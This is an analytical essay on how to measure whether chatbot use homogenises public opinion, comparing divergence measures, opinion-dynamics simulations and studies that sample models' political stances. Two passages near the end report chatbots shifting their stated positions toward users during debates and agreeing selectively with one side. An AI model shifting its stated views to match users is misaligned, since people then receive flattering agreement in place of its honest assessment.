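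The method doesn't work at full consensus. Mean KL doesn't grow when a society first reaches consensus, so the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite number of clusters. Adams and colleagues reply that anyone can recognise a consensus by looking at the opinions. That is true in a simulation, but it is little help to someone who wants to measure whether a society is becoming homogeneous.

Adams and colleagues could not use KL on the Hegselmann-Krause model. That model gives each agent a single number as its opinion, which they converted into a uniform distribution over all opinions within ε of it. Unless two agents agree exactly, each one's range includes opinions that the other's excludes, so the KL between them is infinite, as it is for two survey respondents who tick different boxes.

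### What happened to mean Hellinger distance

Hellinger distance worked on both models. With the evenly spread opinions of the Hegselmann-Krause model, the squared distance rises in proportion to the gap between two agents and reaches its maximum of 1 when the gap is 2ε. If the clusters end up more than 2ε apart, a pair of agents scores 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they are not. The mean is then the share of pairs in different clusters, which is 50% for two equal clusters and 86% for seven. Hellinger distance reduces to the same statistic in a tick-box survey.

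In both models, mean Hellinger distance distinguished between degrees of polarisation. It followed much the same pattern as the spectral radius and generally varied less from run to run. But in the Martins model it never fell to zero, and even runs that reached consensus ended above about 0.1. Runs with the highest initial uncertainty, 0.5, started below 0.1 and rose above it as the agents came to agree.

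These figures are probably squared distances, because they start below 0.1. If the agents begin evenly spread across the scale, as they do in Martins's own simulations, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a mean squared distance of about 0.08 and a mean unsquared distance of about 0.23.

Adams and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure never reached zero. The agents never fully agreed, and in the later stages of the simulations they split into many small groups with slightly different opinions. Mean Hellinger distance gave earlier warning of this split than the other measures did.

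### When certainty looks like disagreement

The rise during consensus is a problem for anyone who wants to measure homogenisation, because it means that Hellinger distance can go up while opinions converge. This happens because both measures judge the gap between two opinions relative to how uncertain the two people are. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, the formulas are:

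KL = d² / (2σ²)

H² = 1 − exp(−d² / (8σ²))

The Hellinger formula is a special case of the one in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance* (2020), which also covers unequal standard deviations. Adams and colleagues print the general formula without the minus sign in the exponent. This is presumably a misprint, since two equally uncertain agents could then never have a squared distance above zero.

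Suppose two neighbours disagree about what share of the road charge's revenue should go to buses. One favours 40% and the other 60%, so their opinions are 0.2 apart, and at first both are very unsure. The table shows how the two measures change if both neighbours become more certain. KL is in natural logarithms, as in the paper.

| | Gap between opinions | Standard deviation of each | KL | Squared Hellinger distance |
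|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| More certain | 0.2 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.86 |
| More certain and closer | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.39 |

When both standard deviations fall from 0.5 to 0.05, KL becomes 100 times as large and squared Hellinger distance rises from 0.02 to 0.86, even though neither neighbour has changed the share they favour. In the last row, the neighbours have also moved halfway toward each other, but KL is still 25 times its original value. An analyst looking only at the two measures would conclude that the neighbours had grown apart.

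At the end of Martins's long run, the uncertainty is 0.000016. Two agents whose opinions differ by only one ten-thousandth of the scale then have a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

This is arguably a reasonable way to measure disagreement. Two people who are sure of different answers disagree more deeply than two people who are guessing, and they will be harder to reconcile. Adams and colleagues interpret KL as the amount of information one agent would need to adopt another's opinion, which should rise with certainty. A researcher studying whether people can still persuade each other may want such a measure.

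A monitor for homogenisation needs to separate changes in people's views from changes in their confidence, because a chatbot could plausibly cause both. If it made users more confident, that could hide a real convergence in their views. If it made them less confident, perhaps by listing good arguments on both sides, KL and Hellinger would fall even if nobody's best guess had changed, and the fall could be mistaken for convergence. The simplest solution is to report the average gap between people's best guesses and their average uncertainty separately.

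### How much applies to real people

Adams and colleagues suggest that their measures could be used to monitor social networks in real time, but they tested them only on simulated societies and name real data as future work. Their simulations also contain no AI model. The agents are all of the same kind and influence each other, and no single source talks to everyone. The results therefore show how the measures behave when a society splits or converges through conversation, but they provide no direct evidence about whether the measures would detect people's opinions drifting toward a shared model's.

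Estimating clusters from KL divergence is the method least likely to work outside the simulations. It requires knowing how many conversations have taken place, which nobody knows for a real city, and it works only if agreement makes people more certain in the way the Martins model assumes.

The same team tested that assumption on people. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022) reports an online game in which 257 people played 3,760 rounds of searching for a hidden dot. Players first saw a blue circle, which represented their own opinion and had an 80% chance of containing the dot. Then they saw a red circle, which represented a rumour, and a traffic light that showed whether the rumour was 20%, 50% or 80% reliable. Finally, they drew their own circle, with its position representing their new opinion and its size their new uncertainty.

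When the red and blue circles overlapped, the Martins model explained 14% of the variation in how far players moved toward the rumour, but only 0.3% in how much they changed the size of their circle. The game set a minimum circle size, which may have weakened the second result. When the circles were far apart, players mostly seemed to choose between keeping the blue circle, adopting the red one and compromising, whereas the model predicts that they would ignore a distant opinion. The exponential growth of mean KL comes from the model's rule for uncertainty, the part that fitted the players' behaviour worst.

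The pairwise averages also need a distribution for each person, which few surveys record. If a question has a numerical answer, people can give a best guess and a range instead of spreading points over the options. For example, a survey could ask, "What share of the revenue should go to buses, and what are the lowest and highest shares you would consider reasonable?" It is less clear what a range would mean for a question such as whether the charge is fair.

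KL can compare a whole group with a reference without using individual distributions, as with the distance to the model. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* uses it this way on data from human participants. The study measures polarisation as the KL between the distribution of the information that people chose to gather and the single-peaked distribution expected from a random sample.

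## What pattern would drift toward a model leave in the numbers?

If a city's residents started taking their opinions from a chatbot, the distance between the city's opinion distribution and the model distribution would usually fall at first. It can rise again later, and it can end up larger after everyone has adopted the chatbot's view than before anyone had.

Suppose the city also has to decide whether to build a tram line, and 20% of residents give each of the five answers. The chatbot's responses are more often neutral, with 60% expressing "neither", 20% "support", 10% "oppose", and 5% each of the two strong answers. The adoption share, s, is the fraction of residents who have taken their answer from the chatbot. These residents come equally from all five groups, and everyone else keeps their old answer.

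Every figure in the tram example is calculated from the formulas, not taken from a survey or published study. KL and JS are measured in nats (using natural logarithms), so the maximum JS is 0.69 instead of 1.

### Two ways to follow a model

In case A, the model gives different residents different replies, and those who follow it end up divided in the same proportions as its replies. Of every 100 who follow it, 60 answer "neither", 20 answer "support", and so on. In case B, everyone who follows the model adopts its most common answer, "neither".

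| Adoption share | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: KL(city, model) | 0.473 | 0.386 | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Case A: squared Hellinger distance | 0.112 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Case A: chance that two residents differ | 80.0% | 79.8% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 58.5% |
| Case B: KL(city, model) | 0.473 | 0.335 | 0.069 | 0.278 | 0.511 |
| Case B: squared Hellinger distance | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
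| Case B: chance that two residents differ | 80.0% | 79.2% | 60.0% | 15.2% | 0% |

If residents move toward the model's proportions, both distances fall steadily to zero. If they all switch to "neither" instead, the distances fall faster at first, reach their lowest point when a little over half the city has switched, and then climb. Once everyone has switched, KL is higher than at the start, squared Hellinger distance has doubled, and JS divergence has risen from 0.109 to 0.164. The distances end higher because 40% of the model's responses still express some other answer, which nobody in the city now gives.

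Few cities will ever have enough residents switch to "neither" for the distance to rise above its starting value. That takes 94% of residents for Hellinger distance, 99% for KL(city, model) and about 90% for KL(model, city), which becomes infinite at 100%. But the rise comes much sooner if the city resembles the model at the start. If the city's opinion distribution already matched the model's, the first residents to switch to "neither" would increase the distance, even though they were following the model.

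At low adoption shares, variety is a much weaker signal than distance. When 10% of residents have followed the model, KL has fallen by 18% in case A and 29% in case B, but the chance that two residents differ has fallen by less than one percentage point in both. An even split has the most variety possible, and small departures from it barely reduce variety. In case A the loss of variety is 21.5 percentage points times the square of the adoption share, so doubling the share quadruples the loss. At 10% adoption the loss is about 0.2 points, which would take a very large survey to detect.

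Variety can even increase as people drift toward the model. In the road-charge city, half the residents were strongly opposed, an answer the model never gave. If 10% of all residents took their answers in the model's proportions, the chance that two residents differ would rise from 68% to 71%, because some people would move out of the largest group. It would stay above 68% until about 89% of residents had followed the model. Someone monitoring only variety would therefore conclude that opinion had become more diverse even when most of the city was getting its answers from the model.

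### Why complete agreement can look like distance

*Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) gives an identity that explains why the distance rises in case B:

average KL from each person to the model = KL from the city to the model + average KL from each person to the city

The last term measures spread. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer and 1.61 when people are evenly split over five answers. For someone who picks one answer, KL to the model is how surprising that answer would be coming from the model. This is 0.51 for "neither" and 3.00 for "strongly oppose". The table shows the three terms in case B.

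| Adoption share | Average person to model | City to model | Average person to city (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 0.07 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

The average person's KL to the model falls in a straight line, because each group of new adopters reduces it by the same amount. Spread falls slowly at first and then quickly. Once spread falls faster than the average person's KL, the city's distance to the model has to rise to make up the difference.

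The average person's KL never reverses direction, so it might seem simpler to monitor, but it mixes spread with distance, which an analyst needs to see separately. It is 0.51 when everyone in the city answers "neither" and 1.16 when the city's opinion distribution matches the model's exactly, so a city where everyone gives the same answer looks closer to the model than a city that matches it.

### Do chatbots give everyone the same answer?

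Case A requires a chatbot that gives different people different answers to the same question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found little variation of this kind in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They described survey respondents to GPT-4o by traits such as age, income and party, and asked it to answer opinion questions as those people would. They ran each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times. It gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations, and more than nine times out of ten for 80%.

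When Jang and colleagues told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. It gave the right percentages when they asked it to describe the distribution instead, so the cause was not a lack of information about the alternatives. The researchers trace much of the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. In one family of open models, OLMo-2, the mismatch with the requested distribution grew at every stage of that training.

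So a model distribution could look varied because an analyst used many different prompts, while residents who all asked about the tram in similar words got "neither" almost every time, which would produce case B. Real users vary their wording and mention their own circumstances, which would move the result toward case A. If the analyst used only the residents' wording, the model distribution would be nearly all "neither". The two cases would then be almost the same, and the distance would keep falling as people switched.

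### Reading spread and distance together

In case B, KL(city, model) is 0.28 when 15% of residents have switched to "neither", and 0.28 again when 90% have. The distance alone can't show whether the model has had a modest influence or has almost eliminated disagreement. The chance that two residents differ can, because it falls from 78% at the first point to 15% at the second. But that chance alone can fail to show a mass change of sides, as in the road-charge city.

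A monitor therefore needs to measure both the spread among users and their distance to the model. The table gives the most likely interpretations of each combination. It leaves out other causes, such as a news event that moves opinion in the same direction as the model.

| Spread among users | Distance to the model | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | People are becoming more alike and closer to the model, as in case A and the first half of case B |
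| Falls | Steady | People are near the turning point in case B, or agreeing on something unrelated to the model |
| Falls | Rises | People are agreeing on a different answer, or have overshot the model by nearly all giving its most common answer |
| Steady | Falls | An evenly divided population is starting to drift, or people are switching to camps the model favours |
| Steady | Steady | Nothing has changed, or changes in different groups have cancelled out |
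| Steady | Rises | Opinion is moving away from the model without losing variety |
| Rises | Falls | The model is breaking up a dominant camp, as in the road-charge city |
| Rises | Rises | People are moving apart and away from the model, perhaps because they are reacting against it or using different models |

Opinions can be growing more alike even when the numbers fit the second row, which is easy to misread as reassuring. In case B, as the adoption share rises from 50% to 60%, KL stays at 0.069 but the chance that two residents differ falls from 60% to 51%.

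The third row could mean two very different things, and the share of residents who give the model's most common answer can help tell them apart. If that share has risen above the model's own 60%, people may have moved toward the model and gone past it. If it has fallen, they are agreeing on something else.

### A model of how people absorb a chatbot's style

Adams and colleagues could track only spread because their simulations had no AI model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, a July 2026 paper by Thejaswi and colleagues, tracks both quantities with JS divergence. It is a mathematical study of writing style that explicitly excludes what people think and argue, and its simulations use invented writers.

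They represent each writer's style as a distribution over features such as word choices and sentence structures. Every time a writer uses the model, their style moves part of the way toward a target, which is itself a mixture of the style they prefer and the model's style:

new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × target

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

Here α is how quickly the writer adapts, and λ is how strongly they conform, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a writer chooses "also" over "moreover" 80% of the time, while the model does so 20% of the time. If λ is 0.5, the writer's target is 50%. If α is 0.2, the writer's use of "also" drops to 74% after one round and 69% after two, and then settles at 50% over later rounds.

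If everyone has the same target, diversity decays exponentially. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that the average JS divergence between writers after t rounds is at most 2e^(−αt), where α is the speed of the slowest writer. If that writer closes 5% of the gap to the target each round, 106 rounds guarantee an average below 0.01.

If people keep some attachment to their own styles, the differences between them stop shrinking before they reach zero. With a fixed model and the same λ for everyone, the difference between any two writers shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. At λ = 0.5, half of every difference remains, however long they use the model.

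By the same rule, if every resident moved 10% of the way toward the model, the city's average would move as far as if 10% of residents had moved all the way, as in case A. A survey in which people tick one box could not distinguish between the two cases.

### Fixed, retrained and personalised models

Developers may use people's writing to train later models. In the paper's version with retraining, the shared model moves toward its users' average style after each round. The model's original style eventually disappears, and the shared norm becomes a weighted average of the users' preferred styles. Writers who conform less have more weight, so someone with λ = 0.1 has nine times as much influence on the norm as someone with λ = 0.9.

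If λ is the same for everyone, retraining a shared model changes where people end up but not how far apart they are. Personalisation keeps them further apart by giving each writer their own model, which learns partly from that writer and partly from everyone. Thejaswi and colleagues use ρ for the share of feedback that comes from the model's own user. Personalisation multiplies the difference that would remain between any two writers under a shared model by 1/(1 − ρλ). If ρ is 1, each model learns only from its own user, and everyone eventually returns to their preferred style.

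Applying these rules to opinions requires the extra assumption that people absorb views the way the paper assumes they absorb style. The next table shows the results for the tram under that assumption. Residents start in five equal camps, each completely certain of a different answer, and λ is 0.5. Each personalised model gets two-thirds of its feedback from its own user. By the end, people have mixed opinions, which a survey could record by asking them to spread 100 points over the answers. The JS figures are averages over people or pairs.

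| | At the start | Fixed shared model | Retrained shared model | Personalised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JS between two residents | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| JS between a resident and their own model | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| JS between two residents' models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| KL from the city to the original model | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Chance that two residents tick different boxes | 80% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

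With personalised models, residents end up very close to their own models but far from each other. Someone who began certain of "support" ends up putting 80 points on it and 5 on each of the other answers, while their model puts 60% on "support" and 10% on each of the others. Anyone who looked only at the small distance between people and their models could wrongly conclude that everyone had come to think alike.

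With retraining, residents become much more alike, but a tick-box survey would not show it. Each resident has moved toward the city's average, which hasn't changed. If people tick each box with a probability equal to the share of points they give it, the totals stay at 20% each. The distance from the city to the current model falls to zero only because the model has moved to the city's average. Analysts therefore need a record of the model's original distribution to tell whether the people or the model moved.

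The first row also shows a weakness of JS divergence. The gap in points between any two residents is identical under the fixed and retrained models, but the average JS is 0.18 in one and 0.16 in the other, because JS gives more weight to a difference between two small shares than to an equal difference between two large ones. Thejaswi and colleagues therefore also report the average squared difference between distributions, which changes only if the gaps between people do.

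### What the style simulations found

Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers with 10 abstract style features over 200 rounds, and repeated this 100 times. They drew each writer's speed and conformity at random. Average JS divergence between writers fell from about 0.175 to about 0.057 with a retrained shared model, and to 0.095 with personalised models that got two-thirds of their feedback from their own user. With a fixed model, it ended between those two values. When the personalised models learned only from their own users, it fell only to 0.171.

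Retraining reduced diversity more than a fixed model did, mostly because the simulated writers conformed to different degrees. When the researchers made all the writers conform equally, the squared differences were the same with and without retraining, which matches the proof. The numbers depend on the invented settings, and Thejaswi and colleagues say the results are not estimates of how much real writing will converge.

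The timing may be more useful to a monitor. In all the simulations, diversity fell below its final level after about five rounds and then partly recovered. With personalised models, this was because every writer began with the same basic model, and the models took time to adapt. An analyst who measured diversity soon after a new chatbot became popular could therefore overestimate the lasting loss.

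The paper also offers an explanation for why people would choose to conform. Its writers' work looks more polished when it is close to the model's norm, but they lose authenticity by giving up their own style, and they also value being distinctive. Each writer's distinctiveness helps the others stand out by contrast, but no writer takes this benefit into account. Suppose the weight on polish is 3 and the weights on authenticity and distinctiveness are both 1. Each writer then chooses λ = 2/3, although λ = 1/2 would be best for the group and would leave 2.25 times as much diversity, measured in squared differences. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that writers differ from the model in unrelated ways. If two writers have similar styles, one can stand out more when the other conforms more.

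### Do people keep a view of their own?

A fixed preferred style strongly affects these results. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulates opinions without one. Each of the 500 agents averages opinions similar to its own, following Hegselmann and Krause's rule, and can also consult an AI "Oracle" that reports the whole community's average opinion.

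If every agent always gave the Oracle some weight, even only 1%, all opinions converged, because nothing pulls an agent back toward a view of its own. In a cluster that hears only from itself and the Oracle, a weight of 1% closes 1% of the remaining gap to the average at every step, so about a third of the gap is left after 100 steps and 1% after 460. But in the style model, a conformity of 1% permanently leaves 99% of every difference. The long-term effect of a weak influence therefore depends on whether people keep returning to their own views, and measuring spread and distance over a few months would reveal little about whether they do.

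Separate clusters usually survived when agents listened to the Oracle only if its opinion was already close to theirs. But even then, all the clusters sometimes merged if agents accepted a wide range of opinions and gave the Oracle little weight. Rodrigo suggests that a weak Oracle moves agents slowly enough for them to bring others along.

In another set of simulations, every agent also had direct access to the truth. Opinions converged on the truth with or without the Oracle, though the Oracle sometimes delayed convergence. The spread among the agents fell, and so did their distance to the Oracle, because the Oracle's opinion was their average. A monitor would have shown the pattern expected from strong AI influence, even when the Oracle was slowing convergence.

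### Different models for different groups

People could also converge on several models instead of one. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. To see what would happen if developers trained each model on its own users' feedback, they made two copies of each of several open models and trained one copy on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican one.

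The copies then gave different answers to 12–41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. In every run, the differences went in the expected political direction on average. In a test with a smaller model, pooling the feedback from both audiences reduced the share of different answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. Lowering ρ has a similar effect in the style model, where more shared feedback makes personalised models more alike. The researchers deliberately made the audiences more one-sided than real ones are likely to be, and they ran each pooling condition only once.

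If this happened with real chatbots, the citywide numbers could fail to show it at all. Suppose two equally large parties disagree about a yes-or-no question. At first, 60% of one party say yes and 60% of the other say no. Each party then follows its own chatbot until both figures reach 80%. The city is still split evenly, so neither the 50% chance that two residents differ nor the city's distance to any unchanged model has changed. But the chance that two members of the same party differ has fallen from 48% to 32%, while the chance that members of opposite parties differ has risen from 52% to 68%. To detect this, a monitor would need to record which chatbot people use and calculate spread and distance separately for each group.

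Personalisation within a single product could also narrow the range of views each person considers, and neither number would detect this. In *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed. Without information about the user, it favoured popular pages, which made different people's selections more alike. With a profile of the user, this effect was less than half as large, but the selected pages covered a narrower range of topics than a random choice from the same pairs. The study tested tastes rather than opinions. If something similar happened to opinions, people could stay as different from each other as before, and a survey that recorded one answer per person would not show that each of them was considering fewer views.

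## How can the model's own distribution of opinions be sampled?

The tram example used assumed shares of chatbot responses, such as 60% neutral and 20% supportive. For a real chatbot, these shares depend heavily on which requests an analyst sends.

### What changes a model's answer

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the answers vary by having 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers collected ten passages arguing for one side, ten arguing for the other and ten written in response to neutral requests. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between that model's two extremes.

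About 88% of the variation was between neutral passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. The ten requests differed in genre, phrasing and the aspect of the topic they mentioned, and these differences affected the result more than anything else. The proportion stayed the same when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero, so random word choice doesn't explain it. Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for only 12%. No language shifted the results consistently in one direction, so an analyst can't apply a fixed correction for, say, Spanish. The researchers used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the language effect may come from the translations.

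Even replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym can change a model's answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to "name a gemstone", and 30% of the answers were "diamond". When Parikh asked 44 of the same models for "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were "diamond". According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), wording associated with one side of a political dispute shifts models' answers toward that side, in both multiple-choice and free-text formats. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists other influences that researchers have found, including the answer format, the order of the options, the user's identity and the model version.

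The side a model takes is often more stable than its exact position. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across nine models and 24 issues, the stance stayed the same under every prompting method in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, and changed in the other 98. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) concludes that giving a model a political questionnaire once does not reliably measure its position, and recommends averaging over many wordings, languages and formats.

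### Repeated answers or real requests?

An analyst could send one question a thousand times or a thousand different requests once each. Repeating one question shows how much a model's answer varies by chance. A monitor needs to know what the whole population is reading, which depends on everything people ask:

share of answer i = Σ (share of requests that are of type k) × (share of answer i in responses to type k)

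The table shows one way the tram figures could arise. All its numbers are invented.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Neither | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 60% | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| From someone who favours the tram | 20% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| From someone who opposes the tram | 20% | 25 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
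| All requests | 100% | 5 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 5 |

Someone who asked the neutral question a thousand times would never get a response against the tram, although 15% of the responses residents receive are against it.

Varying the requests also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of answers. Suppose 60% of all possible wordings lead to "neither", and a given wording always gets the same answer. With 500 wordings sent once each, the standard error of the estimate is about 2 percentage points. With 10 wordings sent 50 times each, it is about 15 points, because the repeats add no information. Real models aren't quite this consistent, but GPT-4o came close in the experiments by Jang and colleagues.

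However, the bottom row of the table is a seriously flawed reference for measuring drift, because it partly reflects the residents' own opinions. Suppose news of a cost overrun turns people against the tram, so that opponents now send 30% of the requests and supporters 10%. The share of responses opposing the tram rises from 15% to 22.5%, so the model's opinions seem to have shifted along with the residents', even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

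A good reference therefore keeps the variety of real requests (the tasks, the formats, the careless phrasing) and removes the users' views.

### IssueBench

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built a set of requests much like this, *IssueBench*, from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of real conversations with chatbots. They filtered the messages for English and political content, grouped similar ones and extracted 212 issues, such as "the legalization of marijuana". They also turned the requests for help with writing into 3,916 templates, with a blank where the issue had been. They deleted any words that suggested a view but kept the original spelling, including errors such as "poeem". Combining every issue with every template, in neutral, positive and negative versions, gave 2,490,576 prompts.

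Another language model then labelled each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. In the 2025 version of *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues tested eight models on 636,000 of the prompts, with five responses to each. For each model, a majority of responses received the same label on at least 70% of the 212 neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a majority label on 180 issues, and on 111 of those the majority of its responses took a side. For instance, it was usually neutral about the ethics of abortion but consistently favoured gender-inclusive language. The 2026 version tests ten models and again finds that such leanings are common.

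These labels don't correspond exactly to survey answers. "Only pro" means a text mentions no opposing argument, which is different from strong support. The labelling model also often mixed up "only" and "mostly", but it almost never assigned a text to the wrong side. A monitor could avoid both problems by merging the five labels into "oppose", "neutral" and "support" and doing the same with the survey answers, but it would then miss changes in how strongly people feel.

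Refusals should be counted separately from answers of "neither". *MillStone* (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a position even when the prompt explicitly asked for one. Counting these refusals as "neither" would make a model that avoids politics look like one that consistently takes centrist positions.

A prompt meant to be neutral can still shift the opinions a model expresses. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared prompts built from templates with more natural prompts written by a language model, which human raters found about as realistic as real messages. On a scale from −2 (climate change is urgent) to +2 (it is not), OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini averaged −1.63 in response to neutral templated requests for information and −0.39 in response to natural ones. The templates used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response",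 which Chalkidis thinks the model treated as implying that the problem was severe. Across 18 neutral settings, responses to templates were 0.48 points from the midpoint on average, compared with 0.07 for the natural prompts.

A Swedish adaptation of IssueBench has a similar problem. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models on 107 proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. One of their "neutral" prompts asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is only one side of the argument. No model mostly opposed any of the neutrally worded proposals. On a scale from −2 to +2, five of the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. Prompting for and against each proposal and averaging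 the results would remove much of this tendency to agree from the scores.

Collections of real conversations also don't show how often people make each kind of request. Chalkidis found only four messages about the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel in the logs behind IssueBench, because most of the conversations took place before the conflict. On several other topics, one side had hardly any messages. IssueBench also covers only writing tasks, but many people ask chatbots for information or an opinion. The companies that run the chatbots have better figures. Without those figures, an analyst can calculate the model distribution under several plausible mixes of requests and see whether the conclusion changes.

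### Are users of different models exposed to one distribution?

If all chatbots gave much the same answers, a monitor could treat them as a single model. In the 2025 tests, Röttger and colleagues compared the models' distributions of labels using JS divergence. Even the least similar pair had an average divergence of 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the 212 neutrally worded issues. The largest disagreements were about Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was more favourable or more neutral than the others.

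A JS divergence of 0.02 is a bigger difference than it looks. On a yes-or-no question, it separates a model that answers "yes" 42% of the time from one that answers "yes" 58% of the time. An average of 0.02 could also come from near-identical answers on most issues and large differences on a few.

The Swedish results suggest that such differences now matter on some of the most contested issues. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. ChatGPT was more cautious, with mostly neutral responses on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok often took a more conservative position than the others on migration, crime and gender. On the third legal gender, 12 of Grok's 77 responses were in favour, 25 were neutral, 37 were against and 3 were refusals. Its average of −0.46 could be misread as mild scepticism because it doesn't show that only a third of the responses were neutral. A monitor should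 therefore keep the whole distribution.

Parikh found much stronger agreement on questions unrelated to politics. Parikh gave 96 prompts to 105 models, eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers when the prompt asked for a tree, and "serendipity" made up 46% when it asked for any word. For 14 categories, Parikh compared each model's most frequent answer with the first answers American students gave in an older study. The top answer made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students'. Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants is drawing "three samples from nearly the same distribution".

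That is weak evidence about opinions, even if it is true of trees, because few political questions have one obvious answer in the way that many categories have one obvious example. When Parikh asked for a virtue, which is closer to a question about values, the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23% of responses.

Whether a new competitor would add variety depends partly on where the similarity comes from. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, using models whose developers had published versions from different stages of training. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, and later train it on preferences or rewards. Responses to open-ended requests were already very similar after the fine-tuning on examples, and the later stages added little further similarity.

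Fortier and colleagues then tried to teach a base model unusual metaphors. After they added a single example comparing time to a sandwich to its fine-tuning data, the model was still more likely to compare time to a river. It took five to seven copies of the example to change this. Base models also converged without fine-tuning when the text started with "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 then compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge.

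This suggests that some of the similarity comes from the initial training text, so a new product trained on similar text might add little variety. But the experiments covered only metaphors on five topics in small open models, and the most common metaphor sometimes changed with later training. Grok's answers in Sweden also show that models can differ considerably on politics. The safest approach is to sample each major product separately and combine the samples only on questions where their distributions are close.

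### When the model moves toward the user

In the retraining example, the distance between people and the current model fell because the model moved. The same can happen within a single conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 American adults and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The other two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against each participant's view. For one of these groups, GPT-4o also had personal information about the participant, including their age, occupation and earlier answers.

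The researchers recorded each person's stance before and after the conversation. To find the model's final stance, they gave it the conversation and asked it to rate its agreement with the proposal. The table shows the results on a five-point scale. The first two rows show the change in either direction beyond the change in the group that read a statement.

| | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
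|---|---|---|
| Change in people's stance | 0.122 (not significant) | 0.179 (not significant) |
| Change in the model's stance | 1.200 | 1.459 |
| Gap between them before | 3.464 | 3.537 |
| Gap between them after | 1.714 | 1.646 |

With the standard chatbot, the gap between the person's opinion and the model's halved, even though talking to the chatbot changed people's views little more than reading a statement did. In 44 of the 84 conversations, the gap closed mainly because the model moved, and in 22 mainly because the person did. An analyst who saw only the gap could have concluded that the chatbot was highly persuasive.

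The experiment may exaggerate how far chatbots shift their positions in ordinary use. GPT-4o was told to start from an extreme position, and on average it ended closer to neutral, not on the participant's side. Some of the shift could therefore be a return to its usual caution rather than agreement with the participant. Whatever the cause, its answers at the end of a conversation were a poor guide to its answers at the start.

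Chalkidis's results suggest that a model's agreement with users on both sides would not cancel out in a large population. When requests for information assumed a favourable view of immigration, GPT 5.4 mini moved 0.78 to 1.62 points in that direction, depending on how the prompts were written. When they assumed a restrictive view, it stayed near neutral with the natural prompts and moved only 0.42 points with the templates. A model that agrees selectively can therefore have a different average position in conversations than it has when nobody has expressed a view.

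### Fixing the model distribution in advance

As with retraining, the remedy is to record the model's distribution with neutral prompts before the first survey and use that record for every later comparison. The distance then changes only when people's answers do, apart from sampling error. A change in distance doesn't show why the answers changed, and a model that already reflects recent public opinion may be close to the population from the start.

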